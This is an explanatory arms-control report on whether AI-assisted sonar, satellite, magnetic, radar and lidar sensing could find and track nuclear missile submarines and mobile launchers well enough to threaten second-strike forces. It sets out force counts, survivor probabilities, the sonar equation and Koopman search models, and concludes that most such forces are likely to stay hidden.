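# AI Tracking of Nuclear Submarines and Mobile Missiles, and Whether Compute Treaties Could Limit It

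## What an attacker would have to find, and why finding most of it is not enough

A nuclear-armed state deters attack partly by keeping weapons that an enemy could not destroy before they fire. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that survive an enemy's first attack. Counterforce is an attack on an enemy's weapons to prevent or reduce that retaliation. Rivals know where fixed missile silos are, so several states also put missiles on platforms that hide by moving. Missile submarines (SSBNs) are nuclear-powered and carry long-range nuclear missiles. Mobile launchers, or TELs (transporter erector launchers), are vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles.

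Some analysts argue that AI could expose hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missiles by picking out faint traces of them in sonar, radar and satellite data. At sea, this claim is known as ocean transparency, the idea that new sensors and AI will make submerged submarines findable over wide areas. Others answer that physics, geography and countermeasures will keep most of the submarines and missile launchers hidden. The dispute also matters for arms control, because governments might try to limit such a capability through a treaty on the computing power that AI needs. Whether AI could expose these forces and whether a treaty could limit that capability both depend on what an attacker would have to achieve.

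### The forces and where they are

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates the arsenals of all nine nuclear-armed states as of January 2026, and its figures add up to 45 missile submarines in six navies. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists 180 Yars and 18 Topol-M mobile launchers. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles and 300 for the intermediate-range DF-26, of which perhaps a third have a nuclear role.

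| State | Missile submarines | Missiles they can carry | Mobile launchers (for the last four states, all land-based launchers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 280 | none |
| Russia | 13 | 208 | 198 intercontinental |
| China | 6 | 72 | 132 intercontinental, 300 intermediate-range |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 64 | none |
| France | 4 | 64 | none |
| India | 4, of which 3 possibly operational | 16 launch tubes on those 3 (one boat can fit up to 12 small missiles into its 4 tubes) | 88 |
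| Pakistan | none | none | 126 |
| North Korea | none operational | none | over 100 medium-range, about 50 short-range, others uncounted |
| Israel | none, but 5 diesel-electric submarines that may be nuclear-capable | up to 20 cruise missiles | 50 |

Nuclear states depend on submarines and mobile missiles to different degrees. Britain's only nuclear weapons are those on its submarines, and it keeps one boat at sea at all times with about 40 warheads. The United States has about 970 of its 1,770 deployed warheads on submarines. Eight to ten of its 14 boats are on patrol at any time, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that China and Russia field mobile launchers, while the United States, Britain and France do not. An attacker trying to disarm Russia or China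 would therefore have to find both submarines at sea and mobile launchers on land. Against the United States, it would have to find only the submarines, though it would also have to destroy 400 silos and the bomber bases.

Much of each force is easy to find on an ordinary day. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) says navies must assume that satellites can detect any submarine in port, in a repair yard or on the surface between the two. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six of China's missile submarines, four at the Longpo base on Hainan Island and two at the Bohai shipyard, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The US Defense Department has credited China with "near-continuous" patrols since 2021, but these evidently have gaps. On land, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that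 Russian garrisons were too small for their new equipment, with support vehicles standing in the open under camouflage nets and whole brigades on temporary concrete.

A surprise attack would catch many of these targets at their bases. A crisis gives the defender time to send submarines to sea and launchers into the countryside, and the *Bulletin*'s analysts think an attack on China would more likely follow a period of rising tension. They write that with launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, it is "impossible" to prevent China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles. This is a judgement, not a calculation, but it suggests that the weapons that matter are those that have left their bases.

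### From search to strike

Most anti-submarine warfare is tactical, meaning it protects ships and coasts against attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines and may be nuclear-powered (SSNs). Strategic anti-submarine warfare is directed at missile submarines, and Stefanick divides it into search, detection, identification and continuous tracking. A disarming attack must also strike every target at nearly the same time. Hunting launchers on land requires the same stages.

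Search means covering the area where a target could be. American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and the random-search formula relates the odds of finding one to that area, the time available and the sensor's range. Detection happens when a sensor picks up something that stands out from the background, such as the sound of a submarine's machinery on passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal. Identification means determining whether the signal came from a missile submarine, an attack submarine or a freighter, or, on land, from a launcher, a timber lorry or a decoy.

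An operator who lowers a detector's reporting threshold finds more real targets but also gets more false alarms, which are reports of targets that aren't there. Stefanick counts this trade-off among the basic limits on signal processing, and it is worst when targets are rare. Suppose an analyst runs recognition software over images of a million vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The software flags 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other vehicles, which would be a very good result. The analyst then has 95 real launchers and about 1,000 false alarms, with no way to tell them apart from the flags alone. Firing one warhead at each report would take nearly 1,100, well over half of those the United States has deployed.

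The usual remedy is data fusion, which means combining reports from different sensors into one set of tracks. A radar echo that coincides with an intercepted radio message is more credible than either alone. But a person or program must decide whether two reports an hour apart refer to the same vehicle, and the defender can use jamming and decoys to cause mistakes. Stefanick doubts that any algorithm can fully compensate for data that are noisy, cluttered and deliberately misleading.

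Detecting a target once is also much easier than holding a track, a continuously updated estimate of where one particular target is. A submarine moving at a slow 5 knots covers about 220 kilometres in a day, so a day-old sighting leaves some 150,000 square kilometres to search. On land, a sighting can be out of date within minutes. Pimpale puts the flight time of a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory at ten minutes for 2,000 kilometres, and a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves nearly 7 kilometres in that time. This is why revisit time, the gap between two looks by a sensor at the same place, is important.

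If a navy sends an attack submarine to follow each missile submarine, that attack submarine can do nothing else while the track lasts, so tracking a whole force takes many boats. Stefanick counts 50 American attack submarines at the end of fiscal year 2022, split about evenly between the Atlantic and the Pacific, and they would have plenty of other work in a war. Russia and China have 19 missile submarines between them.

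The attacker must then hit everything almost at once, because any weapons that survive could be launched in response. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. Pimpale lists six conditions that an attacker must meet together: destroy all the submarines within minutes, forestall launch on warning (firing on evidence of incoming missiles, before they land), destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

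A navy could instead sink missile submarines one by one during a long conventional war, as the American Maritime Strategy of 1986 envisaged doing to the Soviet fleet. The attacks would not have to be simultaneous, but the victim would have warning and a reason to fire its remaining missiles before losing them.

Countries try to stop an attacker at different stages. The United States relies on the size of the ocean and the quietness of its submarines to defeat search and detection, so it needs few other forces to guard them. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and leave from ports close to American allies, so both countries use bastions, which are sea areas near home that a navy defends so its missile submarines can patrol there. An attacker has less water to search in a bastion, but aircraft, surface ships, mines and attack submarines threaten any force that tries to hold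 a track there. Missile range also limits where a bastion can be. The *Bulletin* calculates that even China's newest submarine missile cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, so submarines assigned to strike it would have to sail north, probably to the Bohai Sea.

### The arithmetic of survivors

Losses accumulate along the chain. If each of the five stages works 95% of the time, given success at the stage before, the whole sequence works only 77% of the time. Grant the attacker something better: 100 launchers, each independently under track with 95% probability, and a weapon that destroys every launcher under track. The average number of survivors is 100 × 0.05, or five. The chance that none survives is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times:

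0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%.

To have a 90% chance of missing none of the 100 launchers, the attacker must find each one with a probability *p* such that *p*^100 = 0.9, which gives *p* ≈ 0.999. A system that finds 95% of its targets would almost certainly miss at least one. The share of launchers it misses would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 1,000.

Larger forces are even harder to destroy completely. If Russia dispersed all 198 of its mobile intercontinental launchers, the same 95% chance of destroying each one would leave about ten. Submarines are fewer, which helps the attacker. With a 95% chance of destroying each of ten boats at sea, the attacker has a 60% chance of destroying them all. But each American boat carries 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads apiece, so in the other 40% of cases, when at least one boat survives, roughly 80 or more warheads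 remain.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows how many targets there are, because it can't track a launcher it doesn't know about. The *Bulletin* estimates that China has about 28 DF-41 launchers, based on the number of garages at their bases. It puts China's total number of intercontinental launchers, including silos, at 475, while the Pentagon counts 550. Russia and the United States used to exchange such figures under the New START treaty, but Russia stopped supplying data after 2022 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

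The most doubtful assumption is that tracking failures are independent. A bank of cloud, a clever decoy or a jammed data link can hide many launchers at once. Russia has deployed Peresvet lasers with at least five of its mobile-missile divisions to cover their movements, possibly by blinding satellites, and a laser that works would hide a whole group at a time. Suppose the 100 launchers form ten groups of ten, and the attacker has a 95% chance of tracking each group and otherwise loses all of it. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance of none rises to 0.95^10, about 60%. If the attacker either tracks all 100 or loses all 100, the chance of no survivors is 95%, but there is a 5% chance that every launcher survives. Linked failures thus make a perfect strike more likely but an imperfect one far worse for the attacker. The attacker would find it hard to learn in peacetime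 which case applies, since the defender has every reason to save its best countermeasures for war.

Missile defence reduces how much the first strike must destroy, because interceptors can stop some of the surviving missiles. In the independent case, if each surviving launcher fires one single-warhead missile and interceptors stop each warhead 80% of the time, an average of one warhead gets through instead of five. The chance that none gets through rises from 0.6% to about 37%. If each missile carries three warheads, as the *Bulletin* estimates for the Yars, and the defence must stop each warhead separately, that chance falls to about 8%. With single-warhead missiles, a 90% chance that none gets through would require interceptors that work 98% of the time.

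A government might also accept that some launchers would survive. If it would tolerate retaliation from up to five launchers and had no missile defence, a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would give it about a 62% chance of staying within that limit. Whether any leader would take that risk depends on politics, and the answer could differ between peacetime and a war that is going badly.

### Two routes by which AI might matter

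AI can help an attacker most directly by improving the recognition of targets in sensor data. A trained model can sort through more recordings and images than analysts could review in time, flag a larger share of the real targets, or raise fewer false alarms. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes how small satellites, autonomous vehicles and machine learning might together identify and track mobile launchers and submarines. It also says the same technologies could help a defender deceive an adversary and communicate with its own forces. Stefanick expects protection to improve faster than the threat, because a navy can install and maintain new equipment more easily in its home waters than in distant ones.

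The indirect route is to use AI in design and engineering to make sensors better or cheaper. The attacker then gains by having more satellites or underwater drones, even if the software that reads their data stays the same. Pimpale's argument concerns this route, and depends on AI cutting the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

The two routes use computing power at different times. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to build a model from example data. Inference compute is the number used to run the finished model on new data, and it grows with every hour of sonar recording and every satellite image. Fetter and Sankaran note that the processor in a 2023 smartphone can carry out 17 trillion operations a second. The direct route requires inference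 for as long as the hunt lasts, while much of the computing on the indirect route may be finished years before anyone launches the satellite.

Sensors, data fusion or computing power could limit an attacker's ability to track a whole force. Sensors are the limit if a submarine's signal is too weak to register or no satellite is overhead when a launcher moves. Data fusion is the limit if the signals exist but nobody can join them into reliable tracks amid false alarms and decoys. Computing power is the limit if developers cannot train a good enough model or the attacker cannot process data as fast as they arrive.

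## What sensors can physically detect of a submerged submarine

A submarine stays hidden only if the signals it gives off fade before they reach a sensor, and seawater blocks most of them. Radar, light and other electromagnetic waves reach between a few centimetres and 100 metres underwater, according to *Climate Change and Military Power* (Gilli, Gilli, Ricchi and colleagues, 2024). Sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres, and sometimes thousands, so navies have relied mainly on sound to find submarines since the Second World War. A submarine also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, leaves a wake and reflects laser light, and some analysts expect better sensors to detect these fainter traces. How quickly each signal fades determines how much an attacker could gain from better sensors or software.

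### The passive sonar equation

Passive sonar detects a submarine when the submarine's sound stands far enough above the background noise. Gilli and colleagues write the condition as:

SL − TL − NL + AG + PG ≥ DT

- SL, the source level, is how much sound the submarine radiates.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much that sound weakens on its way to the sonar.
- NL, the noise level, is the background from shipping, waves, rain, animals and the sonar's own vessel.
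- AG, the array gain, is the improvement from combining many hydrophones (underwater microphones) to listen in one direction.
- PG, the processing gain, is the improvement from analysing the signal, for instance by adding up several minutes of a steady hum.
- DT, the detection threshold, is how far the signal must exceed the noise to give an acceptable balance between missed submarines and false alarms.

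Every term is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 10 decibels means ten times the power and an increase of 20 means 100 times. Underwater decibels have a different reference point from those in air, so these figures cannot be compared with decibel figures for household sounds.

Navies keep their submarines' source levels secret. Gilli and colleagues give open-source estimates but warn that they may be inaccurate. Soviet nuclear submarines of the 1970s and early 1980s radiated 150 to 170 decibels on quiet patrol. By the 2010s, Russian boats radiated about 110 decibels and American boats about 95. Chinese boats radiate about 110 to 120. The loudest of the earlier Soviet boats were 75 decibels louder than the American boats of the 2010s, which means they radiated about 30 million times as much sound power.

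The equation also gives the largest transmission loss at which a sonar still works, which engineers call its figure of merit. Take a Russian submarine at 110 decibels. Assume a quiet sea with 60 decibels of noise, an ideal array of 100 hydrophones that adds 20, processing that adds another 20, and a threshold of 10. The figure of merit is then:

110 − 60 + 20 + 20 − 10 = 80 decibels.

Gilli and colleagues also assume that a good sonar in a quiet sea can detect a quiet submarine after its sound has weakened by up to 80 decibels. For an American submarine at 95 decibels, the same sonar's limit would be only 65 decibels.

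Converting that loss into a distance requires a rule for how sound spreads. In open water, sound spreads over a growing sphere, and the loss is 20 × log₁₀ of the distance in metres. Once the sound has filled the water from surface to seabed, it can spread only sideways, like a growing cylinder, and the additional loss is 10 × log₁₀ of the total distance divided by the distance at which cylindrical spreading began. The table switches from the first rule to the second at 4 kilometres, roughly the depth of the deep ocean. It ignores absorption by seawater and losses into the seabed, so real ranges are usually shorter.

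| Submarine | Loss the sonar can tolerate | Range, spherical spreading | Same, with 6 decibels more gain | Range, cylindrical beyond 4 km | Same, with 6 decibels more gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, 95 decibels | 65 | 1.8 km | 3.6 km | 1.8 km | 3.6 km |
| Russian, 110 decibels | 80 | 10 km | 20 km | 25 km | 100 km |
| Chinese, 120 decibels | 90 | 32 km | 63 km | 250 km | 1,000 km |

A six-decibel improvement is a fourfold gain in power. It doubles the detection range under spherical spreading, where sound intensity is inversely proportional to the square of distance, and quadruples it under cylindrical spreading, where intensity is inversely proportional to distance. But the range quadruples only for submarines that the sonar could already detect several kilometres away. The quietest submarines are detectable only at shorter distances, where spreading is still spherical, so the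 same improvement extends the detection range from 1.8 kilometres to 3.6.

### Why processing gains run out

An array needs four times as many hydrophones to gain 6 decibels, which normally makes it four times as long. Listening four times as long gives the same gain if the processor can line up the sound waves exactly. If it can only add up their energy, it needs to listen about 16 times as long, and the submarine may have moved by then.

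The sea also limits both methods. Moving water and shifting sound paths distort a signal, so the sound reaching one end of a long array no longer matches the sound reaching the other end, or the sound that arrives a few minutes later. Beyond a certain point, this loss of coherence makes extra hydrophones and listening time nearly useless. Stefanick reports that researchers are trying to correct for it using data on water conditions, but doubts that their gains will make up for the fall in submarine noise. An ideal array would need about 3,200 hydrophones instead of 100 to close the 15-decibel gap between the Russian and American boats in the table.

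Background noise can also cancel a gain in detection range. Noise in the Barents Sea, where Russia has a bastion, has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping has grown. Under spherical spreading, a 10-decibel rise cuts detection range by about two-thirds. Conditions vary even more with location, season and direction. Stefanick cites measurements from the deep central South China Sea in which background noise differs by 20 decibels, a factor of 100, between winter and summer. East of Hainan, a small change in direction can alter transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. Differences this large can affect detection more than decades of work to make submarines quieter.

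Published estimates for the Miyako Strait, a gap about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific, suggest that the table's figures are generous. A Chinese naval study modelled how far away American systems could hear Chinese submarines there. A ship's towed array would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49. A large seabed array would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90. The slow-submarine ranges are more relevant to missile submarines, which have little reason to go fast on patrol.

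Two submarines can be very close without either detecting the other. In 2009 the British missile submarine *Vanguard* and the French *Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick treats such accidents as evidence of how hard nuclear submarines have become for other submarines to detect.

Most false contacts on passive sonar come from other vessels, and a defender can add more with decoys. A decoy only needs to play a looped recording of a submarine. In shallow water, sound loses much of its high-frequency detail as it travels, which makes the recording harder to tell from a real submarine at long range.

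Another approach is to put the receiver closer to the submarine. An article from City St George's, a university in London, describes distributed acoustic sensing, which measures tiny strains in the optical fibres of ordinary undersea cables. In principle, an ocean-crossing cable could work as one long hydrophone and detect submarines passing above it. But a submarine near the surface is almost 4 kilometres above a cable on a typical deep seabed, and its sound would lose about 72 decibels over that distance. If the cable performed as well as the sonar in the example, it would detect the Russian submarine directly overhead but not the American one. Cables could therefore become able to detect noisy submarines passing over them long before they could detect the quietest ones.

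### How a warming ocean bends sound

Sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second in seawater. Its speed varies by only 1 to 4% with temperature, salinity and depth, but these small differences determine its path because sound bends towards slower water. A layer near the surface can trap sound and carry it a long way. Elsewhere, sound bends downwards, leaving a shadow zone where sonar detects nothing, then returns towards the surface tens of kilometres away in an area called a convergence zone.

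Gilli and colleagues simulated how climate change could alter these paths. They averaged observed temperature and salinity for 1970–1999 and projected values for 2070–2099, calculated the sound speed at each depth, and traced sound through six deep-water areas with the BELLHOP acoustic model. They held submarine noise, background noise and sonar quality constant. The table gives their maximum detection ranges for passive sonar with a figure of merit of 80 decibels.

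| Area | Submarine depth | 1970–1999 | 2070–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay | 100 m | about 10 km | almost 100 km |
| Same | 200 m | 60 km | under 20 km |
| Same | 300 m | 35 km | under 20 km |
| Greenland Sea | 300 m | 60 km | just over 20 km |
| Sea of Japan (sonar also at about 100 m) | 100 m | 10 km | about 45 km |

Detection ranges in the Philippine Sea shrank by 20 to 30%, for example from 10 kilometres to 7. The South China Sea and the waters near Tenerife showed no significant change. Near the Bay of Biscay, a submarine would become much easier to hear at a depth of 100 metres and much harder at 200 or 300. Its captain could go deeper, except when the boat has to come up to communicate. North Korea may not have that option, because its submarines are noisy and cannot dive as deep.

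The study assumed a pessimistic scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions keep growing, and its results are for the end of the century. Thirty-year averages are also a poor guide to what a sonar would detect on a given day. Still, in the simulations, a change in the water alone can lengthen or shorten detection range by a factor of two to ten. By the spherical rule, that is equivalent to 6 to 20 decibels of processing.

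### Active sonar

As submarines have become quieter, navies have turned more to active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. The pulse can be many orders of magnitude louder than a modern submarine, so active sonar can usually detect quiet submarines from farther away than passive sonar can.

But the sound weakens on the way out and again on the way back. With spherical spreading each way, doubling the range takes a 12-decibel improvement, so a 6-decibel gain in processing extends the range by only about 40%. Most active sonars also use frequencies between 1,000 and 10,000 hertz, which seawater absorbs more strongly than the low-frequency hum of machinery. Stefanick cites ranges of 3.5 to 5 kilometres for a 10,000-hertz sonar in the Yellow Sea, depending on the season and the sonar's depth, though longer ranges are possible.

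An active sonar pulse reaches the submarine after travelling one way, while the searcher must detect a much weaker echo. The submarine can therefore hear the searcher from much farther away than the searcher can detect it, and can turn away. Navies can reduce this problem by separating the transmitter from several silent receivers, an arrangement known as multistatic sonar. The submarine still hears the transmitter but does not know where the receivers are. Stefanick expects these networks to help mainly the defender of a bastion, who can transmit freely close to home and use them to find intruding attack submarines.

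The main false contacts are echoes from the seabed, the surface, wrecks and shoals of fish. Once these drown out the target, more power does not help, because it strengthens every echo equally, including the target's. Submarines have coatings that absorb incoming sound, and engineers have worked on systems that cancel part of the echo by sending out a matching wave.

Warming could also shorten the range of active sonar. Gilli and colleagues projected that a 2,000-hertz sonar in the Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay would have a larger shadow zone by the end of the century. Submarines below 150 to 200 metres would be particularly hard to detect at distances of 10 to 40 kilometres.

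### Magnetic, electric and gravity sensors

A steel hull becomes magnetised and distorts the Earth's magnetic field around it. Since the Second World War, aircraft have carried instruments that detect this distortion. It weakens with the cube of distance, so it is 1,000 times weaker at ten times the distance. Stefanick puts the practical detection range at about 1 kilometre, and Gilli and colleagues put it at up to 1.5 kilometres.

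Navies demagnetise their submarines to shorten this range. Fetter and Sankaran say analysts commonly assume that such measures remove 95 to 99% of the field, though there is almost no public data. Because the field weakens with the cube of distance, that would cut detection range by a factor of roughly three to five. A conventional magnetometer that can measure one picotesla, or a trillionth of a tesla, would then detect a missile submarine only within a few hundred metres.

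Quantum magnetometers are far more sensitive. The best known, the superconducting quantum interference device (SQUID), dates from 1964 and can measure a femtotesla, a thousandth of a picotesla. Because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, a thousandfold gain in sensitivity increases the range only tenfold, to a few kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an instrument at the theoretical limit might reach 10 kilometres.

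Those ranges assume that the instrument can separate the submarine's field from everything else. The Earth's field varies with geology and the solar wind by amounts many orders of magnitude larger than the smallest field a SQUID can measure. Comparing readings from several sensors cancels some of this noise, and machine learning might help with that. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of open ocean and still reach targets in Russia. Even if each sensor reliably reached 5 kilometres, watching that whole area continuously would take millions of floating sensors. Such sensors would be more useful across a strait, or for following a submarine that a navy had already found.

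A more sensitive magnetometer is also easier to fool. A submarine could release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys, some with fields much stronger than its own.

Electric and gravity sensors have even shorter ranges. A submarine's electric field fades into natural noise within tens of metres, so electric sensors are useful for triggering mines but not for searching. A submarine's gravitational signal is almost impossible to disguise, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an ideal quantum gravity sensor could detect a missile submarine from only about 300 metres away. A large sand wave on the seabed can also produce a similar signal and cause a false contact.

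### Wakes that radar might see

Radar cannot reach a hull at patrol depth, so it can detect a submarine only by its effects on the sea surface. The type usually proposed is synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which uses its own motion to make detailed images by day, by night and through cloud. A fast submarine just below the surface raises waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, according to Fetter and Sankaran. A radar satellite might detect them if it kept its beam on one small patch of sea, but its operators would need to know where to look. When the satellite scans a large area, its resolution is about ten times worse. At 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres, the submarine produces no detectable surface waves.

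The standard theory of ship waves explains this sharp drop. If a submarine moves at speed *U* and depth *d*, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, the height of its surface waves shrinks with depth in proportion to:

e^(−gd/U²).

At 20 knots, this factor is about 0.01 at 50 metres and about 0.0001 at 100 metres. At 5 knots and 100 metres, it is about 10⁻⁶⁴, which leaves a signal too small for any algorithm to recover.

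Turbulence and internal waves are harder to rule out. Internal waves travel beneath the surface along boundaries between water layers of different density. The disturbance behind a submarine can reach the surface some distance back, where it may change the roughness, temperature or natural films that a satellite measures. Stefanick accepts that radar can detect such effects in some conditions, and both the Soviet Union and the United States have put great effort into understanding them. A Chinese simulation study found that radar could identify a wake in favourable conditions, but that the chance fell sharply for slow or deep submarines and in high winds.

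Natural internal waves, currents over an uneven seabed and the wakes of surface ships can produce similar patterns. A country trying to hide its submarines could also transmit false radar echoes. Stefanick finds no public evidence that a satellite radar can find deep, slow submarines with both a high detection rate and few false alarms. The most important trials are probably secret, so this does not prove it is impossible. The same technique might work better for a country protecting its own missile submarines. Attack submarines that enter the shallow Yellow Sea to hunt Chinese missile submarines would have to stay near the surface and may have to move fast, so radar on Chinese drones could have a better chance of detecting them.

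Researchers have also considered detecting submarines by the glow of plankton they disturb and by streaks of warmer or colder water in their wakes. Gilli and colleagues expect ocean warming to make both signals less dependable in some places, as species move and the surface layer heats up.

### Lidar and the laser power it would need

Lidar sends a short pulse of laser light into the water and measures the light that returns. Unlike radar, it could detect the hull itself. Interest grew when scientists working on Guanlan, a Chinese ocean-observation project, described the project as a step towards a "transparent ocean" down to about the thermocline, the layer where temperature falls quickly with depth.

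Stefanick estimates the laser power that a satellite would need to search for submarines. A published model suggests that each pulse would need about 1 joule to get a measurable return from the upper ocean. A satellite in low orbit passes over about 7,000 metres of sea each second, and would need at least three pulses on a target 10 metres across. That comes to about 2,000 pulses a second, or 2 kilowatts of laser power, compared with around 10 kilowatts for the least powerful laser weapons.

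A large satellite might be able to supply two kilowatts, but that would cover only a single line of spots beneath the orbit. Searching a strip 10 kilometres wide would take about 95,000 pulses a second, or 95 kilowatts, even if the operator spread just three pulses over a hull 170 metres long and 13 metres wide.

A lidar's return signal weakens rapidly with depth. If clear ocean water removes 5% of the light per metre, a pulse that travels 100 metres down and back returns with about one part in 30,000 of its strength, before any other losses. From 200 metres, only about a billionth returns. Making the laser ten times as powerful would add only about 22 metres of depth. Quantum lidar would not help much. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that it would add 70 metres of range over an ordinary lidar of the same, extremely low power, but they point out that increasing the power of an ordinary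 lidar is much easier.

Clouds also block the beam, and they cover the Taiwan Strait between 50% and almost 80% of the time. Any object about 10 metres across could cause a false contact. A defender could also mask the faint return by pointing a fairly weak light at the satellite from the surface.

### Sanchez's review and the physical case against it

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, *International Security*, Summer 2026) assesses whether the technologies in the debate over ocean transparency (quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics) could improve the detection of missile submarines. It finds that only AI applied to passive sonar processing can do so, and only gradually. Sanchez considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will materialise in the coming decades.

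The sonar equation supports the same conclusion. AI can raise the processing gain and lower the detection threshold by helping to distinguish a submarine from other sources of noise, but it cannot make the submarine louder or the sea quieter. The sonar in the worked example would need another 21 to 35 decibels of processing improvement, a factor of about 130 to 3,000, to detect the American submarine at 100 kilometres. Stefanick notes that published neural-network detectors still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. There is therefore little sign of an improvement that large.

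Sanchez's conclusion about near-term threats applies only to submarine forces that are currently survivable, and some may not be. Improving sonar by a few decibels would matter much more against a Chinese boat that makes 120 decibels of noise than against an American one that makes 95. Gradual improvement in sonar could therefore be a problem for Russian and Chinese submarines, although both navies are also building quieter boats.

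Those who expect transparency also argue that radar and lidar could detect submarines that are hard to hear. Navies have spent decades making submarines quieter, but a large hull still pushes water aside and reflects light. Stefanick agrees that changing the hull design only marginally affects the wake. If passive sonar has become less useful, sensors that do not depend on sound could matter more, especially as the number of satellites grows.

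This argument is strongest for submarines that run shallow or fast. Attack submarines often have to do both, and even a missile submarine may come up to communicate. The argument is much weaker for a missile submarine at 5 knots and 200 metres, where the surface waves have vanished and almost no laser light returns. It is still uncertain whether internal waves and turbulence from such a submarine leave a mark on the surface that software could tell apart from natural ones. More satellites would provide more images of any such mark, but also of everything that resembles it.

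The City St George's article relies more on using many sensors than on extending their range. It describes cheap uncrewed surface vessels that carry sonar, radar and magnetometers and stay at sea for weeks or months. With enough of them, one would always be near the submarine, so signals would not have to travel far. But a magnetometer with a range of 1.5 kilometres covers about 7 square kilometres, so covering one million square kilometres continuously would take roughly 140,000 vessels.

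## Mathematical models of searching for and following submarines

Watching every patch of sea at once would take an enormous number of sensors, but a navy can instead send a few searchers to sweep the area bit by bit. Because the submarines may move during the sweep, the search has only some probability of finding them. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked on this problem for the US Navy in the 1940s, and planners still use the resulting formulas to hunt submarines and look for people lost at sea.

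### The random-search formula

A searcher's sweep width is the width of the strip of sea it effectively clears as it moves. If a sonar always detects a submarine within 10 kilometres on either side and never beyond, its sweep width is 20 kilometres. Real sensors have no such sharp cutoff, so the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* defines sweep width as the area under a curve showing the chance of detection at each distance from the searcher's track. A sonar with a 50% chance of detecting a submarine out to 20 kilometres on either side also has a sweep width of 20 kilometres.

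The Coast Guard text derives the random-search formula as follows:

1. Put a stationary target at a random point in an area *A*. A searcher with sweep width *W* follows a random path of length *L*.
2. Cut the path into *m* short pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of *WL*/*m*, so its chance of missing the target is 1 − *WL*/(*mA*).
3. If the pieces are independent, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − *WL*/(*mA*))^*m*.
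4. As *m* grows, this approaches exp(−*WL*/*A*), where exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

Several searchers moving at the same speed cover a total path of *L* = *nvt*, which gives:

P = 1 − exp(−*nWvt*/*A*)

- *P* is the chance that at least one searcher detects a given target.
- *n* is the number of searchers.
- *W* is the sweep width of each, in kilometres.
- *v* is their speed, in kilometres an hour.
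- *t* is the time they spend searching, in hours.
- *A* is the area where the target could be, in square kilometres.

The fraction *nWvt*/*A* is the coverage, which is the total area swept divided by the area to search. A coverage of 1 gives a 63% chance of detection, because a random path crosses some places twice and misses others. Reaching 95% takes a coverage of 3, and reaching 99% takes 4.6. A searcher with an ideal sensor would be certain to find a stationary target at a coverage of 1 by following evenly spaced parallel tracks instead of a random path.

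Parallel search tracks are less effective against a moving submarine, because it may enter water the searcher has already swept. Abd El-Fadeel (1985), in *A Mathematical Model for Calculating Non-Detection Probability of a Random Tour Target*, found that the random-search formula fits a target that travels in straight legs that are long relative to the size of the search area. If the legs are short, the target moves like a diffusing particle and the odds of detection are different. Neither model covers a crew that hears the searcher and evades it.

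### Ten attack submarines against five missile submarines

Stefanick uses these ideas to model an American campaign against either Russia or China. In the model, five missile submarines are at sea in about 3 million square kilometres of water, each in its own zone of 600,000 square kilometres. The US Navy knows the zones' boundaries and sends two attack submarines into each. The attack submarines have a sweep width of 20 kilometres and move at 10 kilometres an hour, slowly enough to stay quiet and navigate in shallow water.

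Each pair sweeps 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 square kilometres an hour, or 9,600 a day. If the missile submarines stayed still, an orderly search would find all five in 63 days. If they move at a few kilometres an hour, the navy needs about 180 days by Stefanick's figures, or 187 without rounding, to have a 95% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all five is then 0.95^5, or 77%. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10%, and the chance of having found just one or two is 28%.

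A 6-decibel gain from better processing might double the sweep width. The table applies the formula to both cases.

| Search time | One given boat, 20 km sweep width | All five, 20 km | One given boat, 40 km | All five, 40 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 0.001% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 30 days | 38% | 0.8% | 62% | 9% |
| 60 days | 62% | 9% | 85% | 45% |
| 120 days | 85% | 45% | 98% | 90% |
| 180 days | 94% | 75% | 99.7% | 98% |

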